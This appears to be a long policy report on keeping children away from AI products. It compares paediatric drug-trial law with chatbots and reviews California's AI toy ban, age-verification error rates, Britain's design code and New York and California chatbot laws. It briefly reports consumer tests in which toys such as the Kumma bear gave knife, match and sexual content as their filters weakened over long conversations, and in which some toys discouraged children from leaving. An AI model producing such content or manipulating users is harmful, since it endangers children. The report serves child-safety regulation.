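Persuading companies to test drugs in children took longer. In 1979 the FDA ruled that any statement on a label about use in children needed proper evidence. Companies could omit such statements without penalty and gained nothing by running trials, so few ran any. In 1994 the agency told manufacturers to review the data they already had, and accepted extrapolation from adults. It also let them state on the label that the drug's safety and effectiveness in children had not been established. More than half of the responses used that option. The share of new drugs approved with some information for children fell from 56% in 1991 to 37% in 1996.

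In 1997 Congress allowed companies that studied a drug in children to keep competitors out of the market for another six months. The following year the FDA made such studies compulsory for many new drugs. It received more than 115 proposals for studies between June 1998 and May 1999, whereas companies had committed to only 70 in the seven years from 1991 to 1997. A proposal is less binding than a commitment, but the change was still large. A federal court struck down the compulsory rule in 2002 because the FDA had exceeded its powers, and Congress restored the requirement through PREA the next year. The incentive and the requirement now operate together. An FDA overview describes the studies that earn six months of exclusivity as voluntary and those under PREA as mandatory, with no reward.

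The duty has produced many studies, but most of them are late. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025) covers every new drug that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2023 with a requirement for studies in children. Companies had finished 55% of the 222 studies due by the end of 2024, and only 24% by the original deadline. Under the original schedules, 92% of studies should have been complete ten years after a drug's approval, but the researchers estimate that only about 60% were.

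Labels were slow to change too. Of the 117 drugs with studies due, 64 had new information for children on the label. Adding an approval for children took 5.7 years on average, while adding a finding that the drug was unsafe or did not work in them took 8.3 years. The second average covers only seven drugs, so the gap could partly be chance. If it is real, parents and doctors wait longest to learn that a drug is unsafe or ineffective for children, which is the information they most need. Both averages leave out drugs whose labels had not changed, so the typical wait is longer.

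McGonigle and colleagues could not establish why studies ran late, because the FDA publishes only vague reasons. They asked for stronger enforcement, and some of it came soon afterwards. On 3 February 2026, President Trump signed a children's cancer bill as part of a larger spending package (Office of Rep. Michael McCaul, *President Trump Signs McCaul's Give Kids A Chance Act Into Law*, 2026). Karst explains that the package also exposes companies to fines and criminal penalties if they do not pursue their studies in children with due diligence. Before that, the FDA could shame a company with a public letter or, in theory, go to court to stop sales or seize the drug. It still cannot withdraw a drug's approval over such failures.

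Karst thinks the duty is too heavy. Studies in children are slow and expensive, and companies must do them even if the drug sells badly, so the requirement can make a profitable drug worthless. He also says a company might avoid the duty by winning approval for a generic copy of its own product and withdrawing the original, since PREA exempts generic drugs, though he knows of no company that has done this.

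### Whether adolescents need their own trials

Other critics think the law now demands many unnecessary studies. Klaus Rose, a physician who used to work on children's medicines in the drug industry, argues that most adolescents are physically mature enough to handle drugs as adults do. He thinks regulators have mistaken the eighteenth birthday, a legal boundary, for a biological one, and they put teenagers through trials to answer questions that adult data have already settled.

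He is partly right. The FDA accepts that drugs generally move through adolescent and adult bodies in similar ways, and that a company may need no extra data to choose a dose for teenagers. Adolescents took part in 79% of the 338 required studies that McGonigle and colleagues examined. Many of those studies also enrolled younger children, so the figure does not show how many were run for teenagers alone.

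If the disease and the drug's effects are similar enough in adolescents and adults, the international guideline strongly recommends including adolescents in the adult trial or running a trial for them alongside it. This is a better remedy than dropping the studies. Companies used to begin children's trials only after they had finished the adult trials. By then families could get the drug from their own doctor and had little reason to join a trial, which delayed the evidence further.

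Rose's argument is also weaker for drugs that act on mood. In 2004 the FDA ordered its strongest warning for antidepressants after it pooled trials in children and adolescents. About 4% of those taking the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on a placebo. Trials in adults over 24 showed no such increase. Teenagers may clear a drug from the blood as adults do but still respond to it differently, and this difference in response is more relevant to chatbots because they act only on the mind.

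### How far the comparison with AI holds

Drug regulators control the order of research more tightly than the order of access. Outside trials, almost nobody gets a new drug before the FDA approves it. Once it is approved, a doctor may give it to a child even if nobody has studied it in children. Chatbots are in a similar position today, since most American teenagers have used one and researchers have measured little of its effect on them. The history of drug trials offers only limited support for keeping children away from AI. It offers more support for studying AI's effects on them in a sensible order, because paediatricians complained in 1977 about use without study.

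The comparison is weakest on how long the product stays the same. A drug remains the same compound, but AI developers often replace a model within months. The required studies in children were planned to last 5.6 years on average, so a chatbot study of that length would probably report on a model no longer in use.

Drug law has a partial answer to this. PREA applies again when a company changes how people take a drug or what they take it for, but a maker of generics can rely on the original trials if its copy behaves the same way in the body. A regulator could similarly require new evidence when a chatbot gains long-term memory or a romantic persona, and allow smaller updates that pass a fixed set of tests. Those tests would be hard to design. Blood concentration is often a good guide to what a drug will do, but there is no equally good measure for a conversation. Hours of use are a poor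 substitute, because an hour of algebra and an hour of romantic role-play can affect a user very differently.

When a child takes a drug off-label, a doctor has also usually examined the child, chosen a dose and thought about side effects, whereas a child may need only a false date of birth to use a chatbot meant for adults. Deferring the child studies is therefore riskier for chatbots than for drugs, unless the age limit keeps children out. The comparison is closer when an adult controls access to the chatbot, as when a teacher runs an AI tutor in class or a clinic offers a chatbot to its patients.

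The Commission's reasons for studying older children first also need to be applied with care. Teenagers understand a chatbot better than eight-year-olds do and can describe its effects more clearly. But Henney warned that adolescents can talk to doctors and parents but are not always willing to, so researchers who study teenagers first should not count on them to report harm without being asked.

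The rules on risk have odd results when applied to AI. They cover medical products and much government-funded research but not the ordinary launch of a consumer app, so a company could release a companion chatbot to a million fourteen-year-olds without asking an ethics board. A researcher who wants to give the same chatbot to healthy, contented fourteen-year-olds for a year may struggle to get approval. If the board thinks dependence is more than a minimal risk, it must ask how these children would benefit, and the researcher may have no good answer. A trial with lonely teenagers would be easier to approve, because they might benefit directly.

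### When adult evidence about a chatbot carries over

Despite these differences, extrapolation applies to chatbots better than the timetable does. A regulator could ask whether children use a chatbot for the same purpose as adults, whether it behaves the same way with them, and whether they respond to it the same way. The answers below are judgements, since nobody has tested most of them directly.

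| Finding in adults | Does it carry over to children? | What a study of children would add |
|---|---|---|
| How often the chatbot gives wrong answers to set questions | Mostly, because the error is in the system | Whether children ask other questions, and whether they notice the errors |
| How easily users get sexual or violent content out of it | Mostly, if children can use the same tricks | Whether the filters work on the way children write |
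| Whether it weakens a skill the user already has | Poorly, because children are still acquiring the skill | Whether they learn it at all, measured without the chatbot |
| Whether long use leads to dependence | Partly for older teenagers, poorly for younger children | How dependence develops over years alongside friendships |
| A serious injury, such as encouragement of self-harm | Yes, as a warning | How much more often it happens, and to whom |

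Evidence from adults is more useful for learning how a system behaves than for learning how its behaviour affects children. Kempermann and colleagues found that the safety of an answer depends on who receives it, so even a faultless measurement of the system can mislead. A company that tests its chatbot on adults therefore cannot assume that the same answers are safe for a twelve-year-old.

Bad results in adults are also more informative about children than good ones. If a companion chatbot makes many adults dependent, a company would need a strong reason to think children would be spared. But a lack of harm in adults is only weak evidence that children would be safe, as doctors learned when they gave chloramphenicol to newborns. A regulator could therefore use adult experience to keep a product from children, but should be slower to use it to approve one for them.

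A long head start for adults does little to help children where the concern is learning and attachment, because most of the evidence on those effects has to come from children. It would be better to follow the newer advice on drugs and start small, supervised studies of older teenagers while adults are still the main users, then move on to younger children. When a company has to meet its obligations matters as much as the order in which age groups are admitted. A regulator could let a company sell a chatbot to adults in return for a promise to study children later, but American drug companies under the same arrangement finished about a quarter of their studies on time.

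## The case for holding AI products back from children by law

A company that can sell a product before studying its effects on children has little reason to hurry the study. Lawmakers can change that by keeping the product from all children until a set date, or from each child until a set age. On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 867, which bans toys containing companion chatbots until 2031. Some members of Congress want a broader restriction that would bar anyone under 18 from using any companion chatbot.

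### What California's law bans

The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) reprints, bans making, selling or exchanging a toy that includes a companion chatbot, holding one for sale, or offering one to a retailer. The ban ends on 1 January 2031. The text gives no start date, so under California's usual rule for new laws the ban begins on 1 January 2027 and lasts four years.

The law defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or made for children under 16 to play with. It counts a chatbot as a companion if the chatbot gives adaptive, human-like replies and can meet a person's social needs, for example by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. It exempts customer service bots, video game characters that talk only about the game, and voice assistants that form no lasting relationship and are unlikely to stir emotion. A robot that answers questions about dinosaurs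 and remembers nothing about the child might therefore stay on sale. Makers could try to escape the ban by removing memory and affectionate talk, which would also remove much of what the law's supporters object to.

Reports disagree about the age limit because it changed twice. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026), the first version covered children aged 12 and under. The Senate later passed a version for under-18s by 39 votes to 0, and the Assembly lowered the limit to under 16 on 27 August, two weeks before the governor signed the bill. Even the press release on final passage, Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, gives both 16 and 18 as the age limit.

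Anyone injured by a violation can sue. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026), a court can order the seller to stop and award legal fees, plus actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The California Retailers Association wanted shops to be liable only if they knew a toy broke the law, but the enacted text makes no such exception. The state's Department of Justice also expects to investigate and prosecute violations. It would need a team of four costing up to $850,000 a year, which the legislature has to fund.

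### The supporters' reasons

Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, says safety rules for this technology are in their infancy and a pause gives lawmakers time to write them. When he introduced the bill, he said in a statement reported by Gizmodo that companies must not use children as "lab rats for Big Tech". California already has strict rules on choking hazards and toxic substances in toys, and he wants equally strict rules for the software inside them.

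Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored the bill, gives reasons specific to toys in its fact sheet *SB 867* (2026). A single flaw could reach millions of children at once, and an update can change how a toy behaves after a parent has bought it. Young children cannot tell an AI from a person, which makes them easier to manipulate, and they cannot meaningfully consent to a company's use of their data. In a letter to the Assembly, the group called the pause precautionary and said experts would use the time to develop safety standards and consumer protections.

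The American Academy of Pediatrics in California is more concerned with attachment. It told the Assembly that children learn to relate to people through trusted adults, other children and imaginative play. A companion toy is designed to simulate affection, and a young child may come to depend on it without understanding that it is a machine. The Academy considers the bill measured because the bill does not restrict educational technology or ordinary interactive toys.

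Much of the supporters' evidence concerns products other than AI toys. Padilla and Children Now both cite the suicide of a fourteen-year-old Character.AI user, though SB 867 would not have covered that app. The paediatricians cite surveys of adolescents, but some companies sell AI toys for children as young as three. There is little direct evidence about the toys, and an opponent of the ban relies on two of the main studies.

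### What happened to the Kumma bear

Sameer Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, argues in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (2026) that public testing can make toys safer without a ban. The piece came out the day before the age limit fell to 16. His example is a teddy bear called Kumma.

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a yearly report by the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. They bought four toys and could fully test three, because the fourth would not stay online. They asked each toy about guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. A stuffed rocket called Grok and a small robot called Miko 3 deflected most such questions. Kumma, a $99 bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches, and explained how to strike a match. In some conversations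 lasting more than ten minutes, it also discussed sexual topics in depth (Combs, 2025) and raised some of them itself.

Hinduja writes that the bear told these things to a child, but the testers were adults, and they introduced the subject of sex. The test therefore shows what Kumma would say under pressure, but not how often a real child would hear it. The toys also answered the same question differently on different tries. Still, a maker of toys for small children should expect long, odd conversations, and Kumma's safeguards weakened as conversations went on.

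Companies reacted within days. OpenAI suspended the bear's maker, FoloToy, for breaking its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling the bear. Futurism's *Bear Market* reported that it went back on sale after what the company called a week of review and testing. Gizmodo noticed that the company's website again listed GPT-4o as the model behind its toys. FoloToy says PIRG retested Kumma and found it "better behaved". Hinduja reports that the new version no longer explained how to start a fire or took part in sexual conversations. He concludes that the system worked, and that a company that responds so quickly to publicity would respond as readily to enforceable rules.

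The next year's tests weaken the part of this argument that rests on publicity. In November 2026, PIRG reported on seven more chatbot toys (Daily Voice, *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests*, 2026). Two of them, a panda and a bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous items, and the panda listed ten places to look for knives. Their filters also became less reliable as conversations continued, the fault that had made Kumma notorious a year earlier. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's then moved to pull two of the tested toys (toynews-online.biz, *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards*, 2026).

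Publicity led one maker to fix its bear but did not stop other makers from repeating the same mistakes. A charity that tests a few toys every November will also tend to find faults after families have bought the toys. These problems don't count against legal standards, the remedy Hinduja prefers. Both the panda and the bear would have broken a rule that a toy must refuse to help a child find knives, even an hour into a conversation, and a laboratory could test for this before the toy went on sale.

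He also objects that SB 867 treats careful companies like careless ones. One toy might give parents a transcript of every conversation, delete it after 90 days and have working parental controls, while another has none of these. The law bans both, so he thinks it removes any reason to invest in safety. That goes a little too far, since a company might invest now to be ready for 2031 or to sell in other states. But the law does not let a company return to the California market early by proving that its toy is safe, and allowing this would give careful companies a much stronger incentive to invest.

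### Whether a ban stops the research

Hinduja agrees with the bill's supporters that researchers know very little about AI toys. He fears that they will know just as little in 2031, because a sales ban would keep them from gathering evidence. He argues that only ordinary use at home can show how a year with a toy affects a developing child, since a laboratory session shows only how the child responds over an afternoon. Gans made the same point about AI in general, arguing that people learn little by waiting if a harm appears only in use.

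The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* illustrates what a short observation can find. Researchers filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, a talking soft toy, and then interviewed each child and a parent. The toy handled feelings and pretend play badly. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", it misheard, cheerfully called itself "a happy little bot" and invited the child to pick a new topic. When a five-year-old said "I love you", it reminded the child to follow the guidelines. When another three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject.

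Children still hugged and kissed Gabbo. The researchers think this may have been ordinary imagination, but they see a risk that children will confide in the toy instead of an adult. Most of the parents and educators thought AI toys could help children learn to communicate. The researchers kept the study small so that they could watch closely, and they worked in deprived areas, so the results are not an estimate of how often such toys fail. Gabbo missed a child's sadness during a single play session, but one session could not show whether a year of such replies would teach a child to stop mentioning sadness.

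Hinduja points out that the Cambridge team asked for standards, clear labels and testing with real children before release, rather than a ban. George Looker, who runs Babyzone, the charity that helped with the study, went further, saying companies should market these toys only "where a robust evidence base exists" and regulators have set clear safeguards. The researchers say hardly anyone has studied how AI toys affect early development, so Looker's condition, if applied today, would keep every such toy off the market with no set end date.

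Hinduja's claim about evidence is also too strong when applied to a law in one state. Families elsewhere in America can still buy AI toys, so researchers can follow their children for a year or longer. Children in California could serve as a comparison group, though differences between states would be hard to detect if few families own the toys. Researchers would lose this comparison if other states followed California, as consumer advocates urged in December, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026).

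Research inside California is harder. The law lets families keep toys they already own, and it exempts bots used only for "internal research", which probably lets a company test a prototype in its own laboratory. But it does not exempt outside researchers. A university that built a talking bear and lent it to fifty families might be breaking the ban on manufacture, and its lawyers would probably advise doing the work in another state.

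### What a pause would need to fund and permit

Supporters have a partial reply to Hinduja, since they mainly want time to write rules, and some rules, such as one against toys explaining bondage to six-year-olds, do not require a four-year study. A state agency could write tests for dangerous and sexual content within a year, using PIRG's existing work. Advocates add that companies cannot be trusted to decide which toys are safe. Carley (2026), in *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*, cites a January 2026 assessment in which Common Sense Media judged more than a quarter of AI toys' responses unsuitable for children.

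Hinduja observes that children have always been attached to teddy bears, and that psychologists regard this as healthy. In his view, only what the toy says and how it responds have changed, and standards can govern both. But Murray and colleagues found that two of the toys they tested sometimes discouraged testers from leaving, which a teddy bear does not do. A pause should help to establish whether this matters over several years, but SB 867 neither funds that research nor requires anyone to do it. The bill also does not direct any agency to write standards, or specify what evidence should end or extend the ban.

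A legislature that wanted the pause to produce knowledge could add a few things:

- **Permission for supervised trials.** Researchers with ethics approval could supply toys to families who agree. To learn anything about attachment they would need to compare these children with others who got an ordinary toy, and to follow both groups for at least a year.
- **Money for those trials.** Toy companies have little reason to fund a study that could sink their product, and the state's budget estimates for SB 867 cover only courts and enforcement.
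- **Access to the toy's records.** Researchers would need transcripts, with parents' consent, and notice whenever the maker changed the underlying model, or they could not tell which version caused an effect.
- **A way out for individual toys.** A toy that met content standards and did well in a trial could go on sale before 2031. This would answer the complaint about careful and careless makers.

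Ethics boards would find the trials easier to approve if the toy might help the children in them, for instance by building vocabulary in children who are behind in speech. Researchers could also start with older children, as the National Commission advised for drugs. Common Sense Media already divides its advice by age, recommending no AI toys for children five and under and caution for those six to twelve. SB 867 applies the same rule to toys for toddlers and toys for fifteen-year-olds.

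Four years is enough time for a trial of this kind, but only if the trial starts early. Otherwise, the legislature will face the same decision in 2031 about newer toys, with little more evidence than it has now.

### Age limits on chatbots in phones and browsers

SB 867 covers physical toys, but most children who talk to AI use a phone, tablet or computer. In a national survey that Hinduja published with Justin Patchin in 2026, three in five American teenagers had used a conversational chatbot. Nearly half of those users reported at least one harmful experience, such as manipulation, inappropriate conversation or encouragement of self-harm. These experiences are self-reported and vary greatly in seriousness, but they support Hinduja's point that toys are easier to regulate than other chatbots but less important. California does regulate other chatbots by their features. Lecher (2026), in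 *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, notes that the governor signed limits on chatbot sessions in the same package of laws.

The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced in October 2025, would go much further by barring minors from AI companions nationwide and requiring chatbot companies to verify age. The bill was on the Senate Judiciary Committee's agenda in May 2026, when a father of three argued in the Washington Examiner's *False GUARD* (2026) that rules suited to one household can make disastrous national policy. He screens his own children's apps and lets them use chatbots only with him.

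The broader packages that have advanced in Congress are milder. On 29 June 2026 the House voted 267 to 117 for the KIDS Act, which would require parental controls for AI chatbots, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The act would let states keep stricter laws. The rival Senate bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, would require social media platforms to take care to prevent harms such as eating disorders and depression. Hagen (2026), in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, reported that a Senate committee approved the bill unanimously in August and sent it to the full Senate. The two chambers would still have to reconcile their bills.

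In October 2025, without waiting for a law, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. It first limited them to two hours a day, then reduced the limit over several weeks. It also said it would estimate users' ages with its own software and an outside company's tools. Ending the chats gradually was sensible, given the distress that followed abrupt changes to other AI companions. But a limit at one company can send its users to a competitor. A law covering every company would prevent some of that, which is the best argument for legislating even where the largest companies behave well.

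Other governments have mostly restricted particular content or relationships instead of chatbots as a whole. Australian industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion chatbots to check a user's age before allowing sexual content or material that encourages self-harm. The EU AI Act bans systems that exploit age-related vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm, but sets no minimum age. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents agree. A month later China's internet regulator proposed rules requiring a guardian's consent for a child to use an AI for emotional companionship.

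### How well companies can tell who is a child

A ban on selling toys needs no age checks, because shops just stop stocking them. Sellers can still evade the ban. Murray and colleagues bought recalled toys that are illegal to sell, and suing a small manufacturer in China for $1,000 is seldom worthwhile. But an age limit on an app depends on age assurance, and each method fails differently.

Asking for a date of birth is easy but stops only children who answer truthfully. Checking an identity document is much more reliable, though a child can borrow one and adults have to hand over sensitive data. A company can also estimate age from a photograph of the user's face or from behaviour, such as when they are online and what they talk about. In California, app developers will have to request an age signal from the operating system or app store, and a developer that receives one is treated as knowing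 the user's age range, according to the Senate's analysis of SB 867. This avoids repeated checks but fails when a child uses a parent's tablet.

Estimating age from a face is quick and needs no documents, so many companies prefer it. America's standards institute, NIST, reported in 2024 that the best software's average error on a large set of visa photographs had fallen to 3.1 years, from 4.3 a decade earlier. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's. Estimates can be more accurate for teenagers. In Australian tests on school pupils in 2025, they were within 18 months of the true age in about 85% of cases.

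An average error does not show how well the software performs near the age limit, where most mistakes occur. The illustrative figures below assume that estimates are right on average, that errors follow a bell curve, and that the software admits anyone it judges to be 18 or over.

| True age | Mistake | How often, if the average error is 3 years | How often, if it is 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Lets a child in | 6% | Almost never |
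| 15 | Lets a child in | 21% | 1% |
| 17 | Lets a child in | 40% | 21% |
| 19 | Keeps an adult out | 40% | 21% |
| 20 | Keeps an adult out | 30% | 6% |
| 25 | Keeps an adult out | 3% | Almost never |

Even good age-checking software misjudges about a fifth of people who are a year from the age limit. It is much better at keeping out younger children. A limit of 18 with imperfect checks may therefore work well enough to protect twelve-year-olds, but the checks do little to separate seventeen-year-olds from first-year university students.

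A company can let in fewer children by raising the age that users must appear to be, but it then has to check more adults' documents. If age estimates are off by three years on average, admitting only people who look at least 25 lets in fewer than 2% of seventeen-year-olds. It also means requiring documents from about 90% of twenty-year-olds and half of those who are exactly 25.

These figures also don't account for cheating. When Britain began requiring age checks for pornography in July 2025, apps that disguise a user's location rose to the top of the download charts, and some people got past face checks with pictures of a video game character. A child can also ask an older brother to face the camera. Getting around a check takes some effort, so cheating probably reduces the benefit of an age limit more for determined teenagers than for young children. Those teenagers may include the lonely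 ones who are most attached to an AI companion.

Australia has run the largest trial of an age limit so far, though for social media rather than chatbots. Since 10 December 2025, platforms there have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. By mid-January 2026, the government reported that companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, which shows that a law can make large companies act quickly. The count does not measure how many children stopped using social media, because one child may have had several accounts or opened a new one afterward, nor does it measure whether anyone is better off.

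### What age checks cost adults

A company has to check every user's age to keep children out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made this argument about the KIDS Act, which does not explicitly require age verification. Its analyst Joe Mullin wrote that a company liable for users it knows to be minors cannot simply trust what users say, so it will turn to driving licences, passports, face scans and activity records. The GUARD Act would make age verification compulsory, so an adult might have to prove their age before getting help with a tax form.

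Those records attract thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained photographs of identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to dispute a decision about their age. The risk is greater with chatbots because people tell them about illnesses, debts and affairs. Adults who fear that a company could link those conversations to their passport may ask fewer questions. Some adults also have no suitable document.

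In the United States, these drawbacks are also a constitutional problem. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, objects that the KIDS Act would let the government redesign the places where people communicate because a few of them cause harm. In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed Texas to require age checks on pornography sites, reasoning that the state may keep such material from children and that the burden on adults was incidental. Companion chatbots produce a lot of speech that children have a right to hear, so that ruling may not protect a law that bars children from the whole product.

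*When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (NYU CSMaP, 2025) notes that legislators did not write most age assurance laws with chatbots in mind. A pornography site offers one kind of material and can check visitors' ages on entry, whereas the same chatbot may help a user with algebra and later act as a girlfriend. A law could require proof of age only when a user turns on romantic role-play or a persistent companion, which would leave most adults unchecked and let children keep the homework help. But an ordinary conversation can turn into a relationship without anyone changing a setting, and the company would have to recognise when that was happening.

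## The case for admitting children on design conditions

On the day he signed California's toy ban, Governor Newsom also signed SB 1119, which lets children keep using companion chatbots if companies build them to certain standards. Supporters of age-appropriate design would apply the same idea to AI in general. They would let a product admit children on launch day if it suits their age, and otherwise keep them out however long adults have used it.

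Design conditions have practical advantages over a ban. Most American teenagers already use chatbots, and a design rule can remove the features that imitate a relationship while keeping help with subjects like algebra. It also rewards careful companies, which California's toy ban does not. Some errors in age checks matter less, because an adult mistaken for a minor loses a few features instead of the whole product, though a minor mistaken for an adult still gets every feature.

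### The British code

*Age appropriate design* (2022) is the current edition of a code from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. The code came into force in September 2020 and gave companies a year to comply. It applies to apps, games, websites and connected toys that under-18s are more likely than not to use, even if the company intended them for adults. It therefore covers a general chatbot popular with teenagers, but it exempts websites that offer counselling. The code explains how to comply with data protection law, and courts must take it into account where relevant. Companies that seriously breach that law can be fined up to 4% of their worldwide turnover.

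It has 15 standards, grouped here by subject:

| Subject | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Designing the service | Make the child's best interests a primary consideration; assess risks before launch; apply the code according to age; keep to its own published rules |
| Using data | Avoid uses that harm children; collect the minimum; share nothing without a compelling reason |
| Initial settings | Start with high privacy; switch location tracking off; switch profiling off |
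| Dealing with the child | Explain privacy in language the child understands; show when a parent is monitoring; never nudge the child towards weaker privacy; offer tools for reporting concerns |
| Connected toys | Include tools that make the toy conform to the code |

The regulator divides childhood into five bands: up to 5, 6 to 9, 10 to 12, 13 to 15, and 16 to 17. A company can either find out which band a user is in, with as much certainty as the risks call for, or apply the standards to everybody. The bands affect, for example, how to warn a child who tries to weaken a privacy setting. A seven-year-old should get a cartoon or recording, along with advice to leave the setting alone or ask a parent. A sixteen-year-old should get a fuller explanation and a suggestion to check with someone.

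Default settings matter most because many children never change them. Under the code, a company may use only the data its basic service needs until the child chooses otherwise, so personalisation starts switched off. The company may depart from this default only if it can show a compelling reason that serves the child's interests.

Before launch, the company must also complete an impact assessment, in which it describes what it will do with children's data, consults children and parents where it can, and explains why each use is necessary. It then estimates how likely and how severe the possible harms are, including compulsive use and lost sleep, and decides how to reduce them. If a high risk remains, the company must consult the regulator before going ahead.

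Under the code, companies also should not use children's data in ways for which official advice recommends precaution until more research is done. Britain's chief medical officers had given such advice about features that keep children online, so the regulator warned that using personal data to make a service hard to leave would probably break the law. A design code can therefore delay one feature until there is evidence about it, while children use the rest of the product.

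Its main weakness for chatbots is that it regulates data. A chatbot that tells a lonely child "I'm the only one who understands you" may do harm without using any stored information about that child.

### What changed in services

In the summer of 2021, shortly before the code's one-year grace period ended, Instagram started making new accounts for under-16s private. TikTok stopped sending younger users notifications late in the evening, and YouTube turned autoplay off for under-18s. The companies also made these changes in other countries and faced pressure from American politicians, so the code was probably only part of the reason.

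The Information Commissioner's Office began a new push in April 2024. Its interim review, *Children's code strategy* (2025), found that eight platforms had changed their practices in the first year, affecting at least 747,000 British children, or 6% of those aged 3 to 17. Its *Children's code strategy progress update* (2025) put the totals at 11 platforms and over three million child users by October 2025. By August 2026 the number was close to five million, according to MLex's *Platforms' privacy upgrades have reached millions of children, UK watchdog says* (2026). Snapchat and Instagram had improved their location-sharing features, and Snapchat had promised stricter age checks.

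These totals can count a child twice if the child uses two platforms. The regulator also assessed its own work. For the interim review, it interviewed only three platforms, two of which credited the regulator at least partly for changes. The results are good evidence that a design code can alter products used by millions of children, but they do not measure whether those children are safer or happier.

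Britain later gave parts of the code a firmer legal basis. Since February 2026, companies have had to consider children's need for extra protection when they design how a service handles data, according to *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*.

### A code for AI developers

In March 2025, the 5Rights Foundation, a British children's rights charity, published the *Children & AI Design Code*. The voluntary code covers any AI system that affects children, including ones they never use themselves, such as software that grades their exams. Its nine criteria are that a system should be developmentally appropriate, lawful, safe, fair, reliable, transparent and accountable, should uphold children's rights, and should offer a remedy when something goes wrong.

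The code takes developers through nine stages. The notes on the right illustrate how a company might apply each stage to a homework chatbot.

| Stage | For a homework chatbot |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Appoint people with the skills and authority to stop a launch |
| Intentions | Decide whether the aim is better learning or more hours of use |
| Data | Check whether the training material suits the children who will use it |
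| Development | Test with the spelling, questions and misunderstandings of real pupils |
| Deployment | Decide which ages and settings to include |
| Monitoring | Look for harm after release |
| Transparency | Tell children and parents what the chatbot does and where it fails |
| User reports and redress | Let a child complain and get an answer |
| Retiring and moving on | Plan how to end the service |

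The last stage is unusual, and it is useful because people have grieved when companies abruptly changed or closed AI companions. A company that plans how a product will end before launching it can give users more warning. But 5Rights cannot enforce its code, and presents it as a model for later regulation.

### Two American laws on chatbots

New York and California have turned similar ideas into law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reported that the Assembly had passed it unanimously despite opposition from technology and business groups.

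The text of the bill, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists twelve categories of unsafe features:

1. suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has feelings
2. claiming a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority
3. giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals
4. flattery
5. raising the user's emotions unprompted
6. using health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours before
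7. deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical nature
8. any other feature simulating companionship or deceiving minors that the attorney general adds by regulation
9. promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
10. encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help
11. putting engagement ahead of safety
12. sexually explicit material

A company may offer these features only to users it has checked are adults, and it must treat all other users like minors. It can take a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult. Each violation can cost the company up to $25,000.

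California took a more procedural route with SB 1119, which passed the legislature by 39 votes to 0 and 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate. Lecher notes that even OpenAI supported it. The bill is named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027.

Under the enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, a company that admits under-18s must by default turn off long-term memory and notifications for them and limit their use to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, so they stay in place for a child with no linked parent account. For 16- and 17-year-olds, a company may provide memory by default if it has effective controls, for instance to stop the chatbot from returning to topics that put the child at risk.

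The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest, claiming to have feelings, praising the child excessively or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. The company must publish a child safety policy and, before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, assess and reduce the risks to children.

If a chatbot detects a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the law says the company can either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line, although early reports described parental alerts as compulsory for any detected threat. This choice matters for children whose parents are the source of the trouble. If the company learns that a child has seriously self-harmed or died because of the conversations, it must tell a parent where practicable. The law waives the alert where it could put the child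 in serious danger.

Both states mainly switch features off by age and change little for everyone:

| Provision | Whom it affects |
|---|---|
| New York's twelve unsafe features | Under-18s and anyone whose age the company has not checked |
| California's limits on memory, notifications and time | Under-18s, or everyone if the company chooses not to determine ages |
| California's limits on romance, flattery and claims of feelings | Under-18s, or everyone if the company chooses not to determine ages |
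| California's risk assessment before release | Any chatbot that admits children; the company may apply the resulting fixes to all users or to children alone |
| California's existing rules on self-harm content and on revealing that a chatbot is AI | All users |

*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out that many states protect minors only once a company knows, or has reason to know, a user's age, which gives companies a reason not to find out. In California and New York, a company that doesn't check users' ages must give adults the children's version too.

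### A homework chatbot for ages 8, 13 and 16

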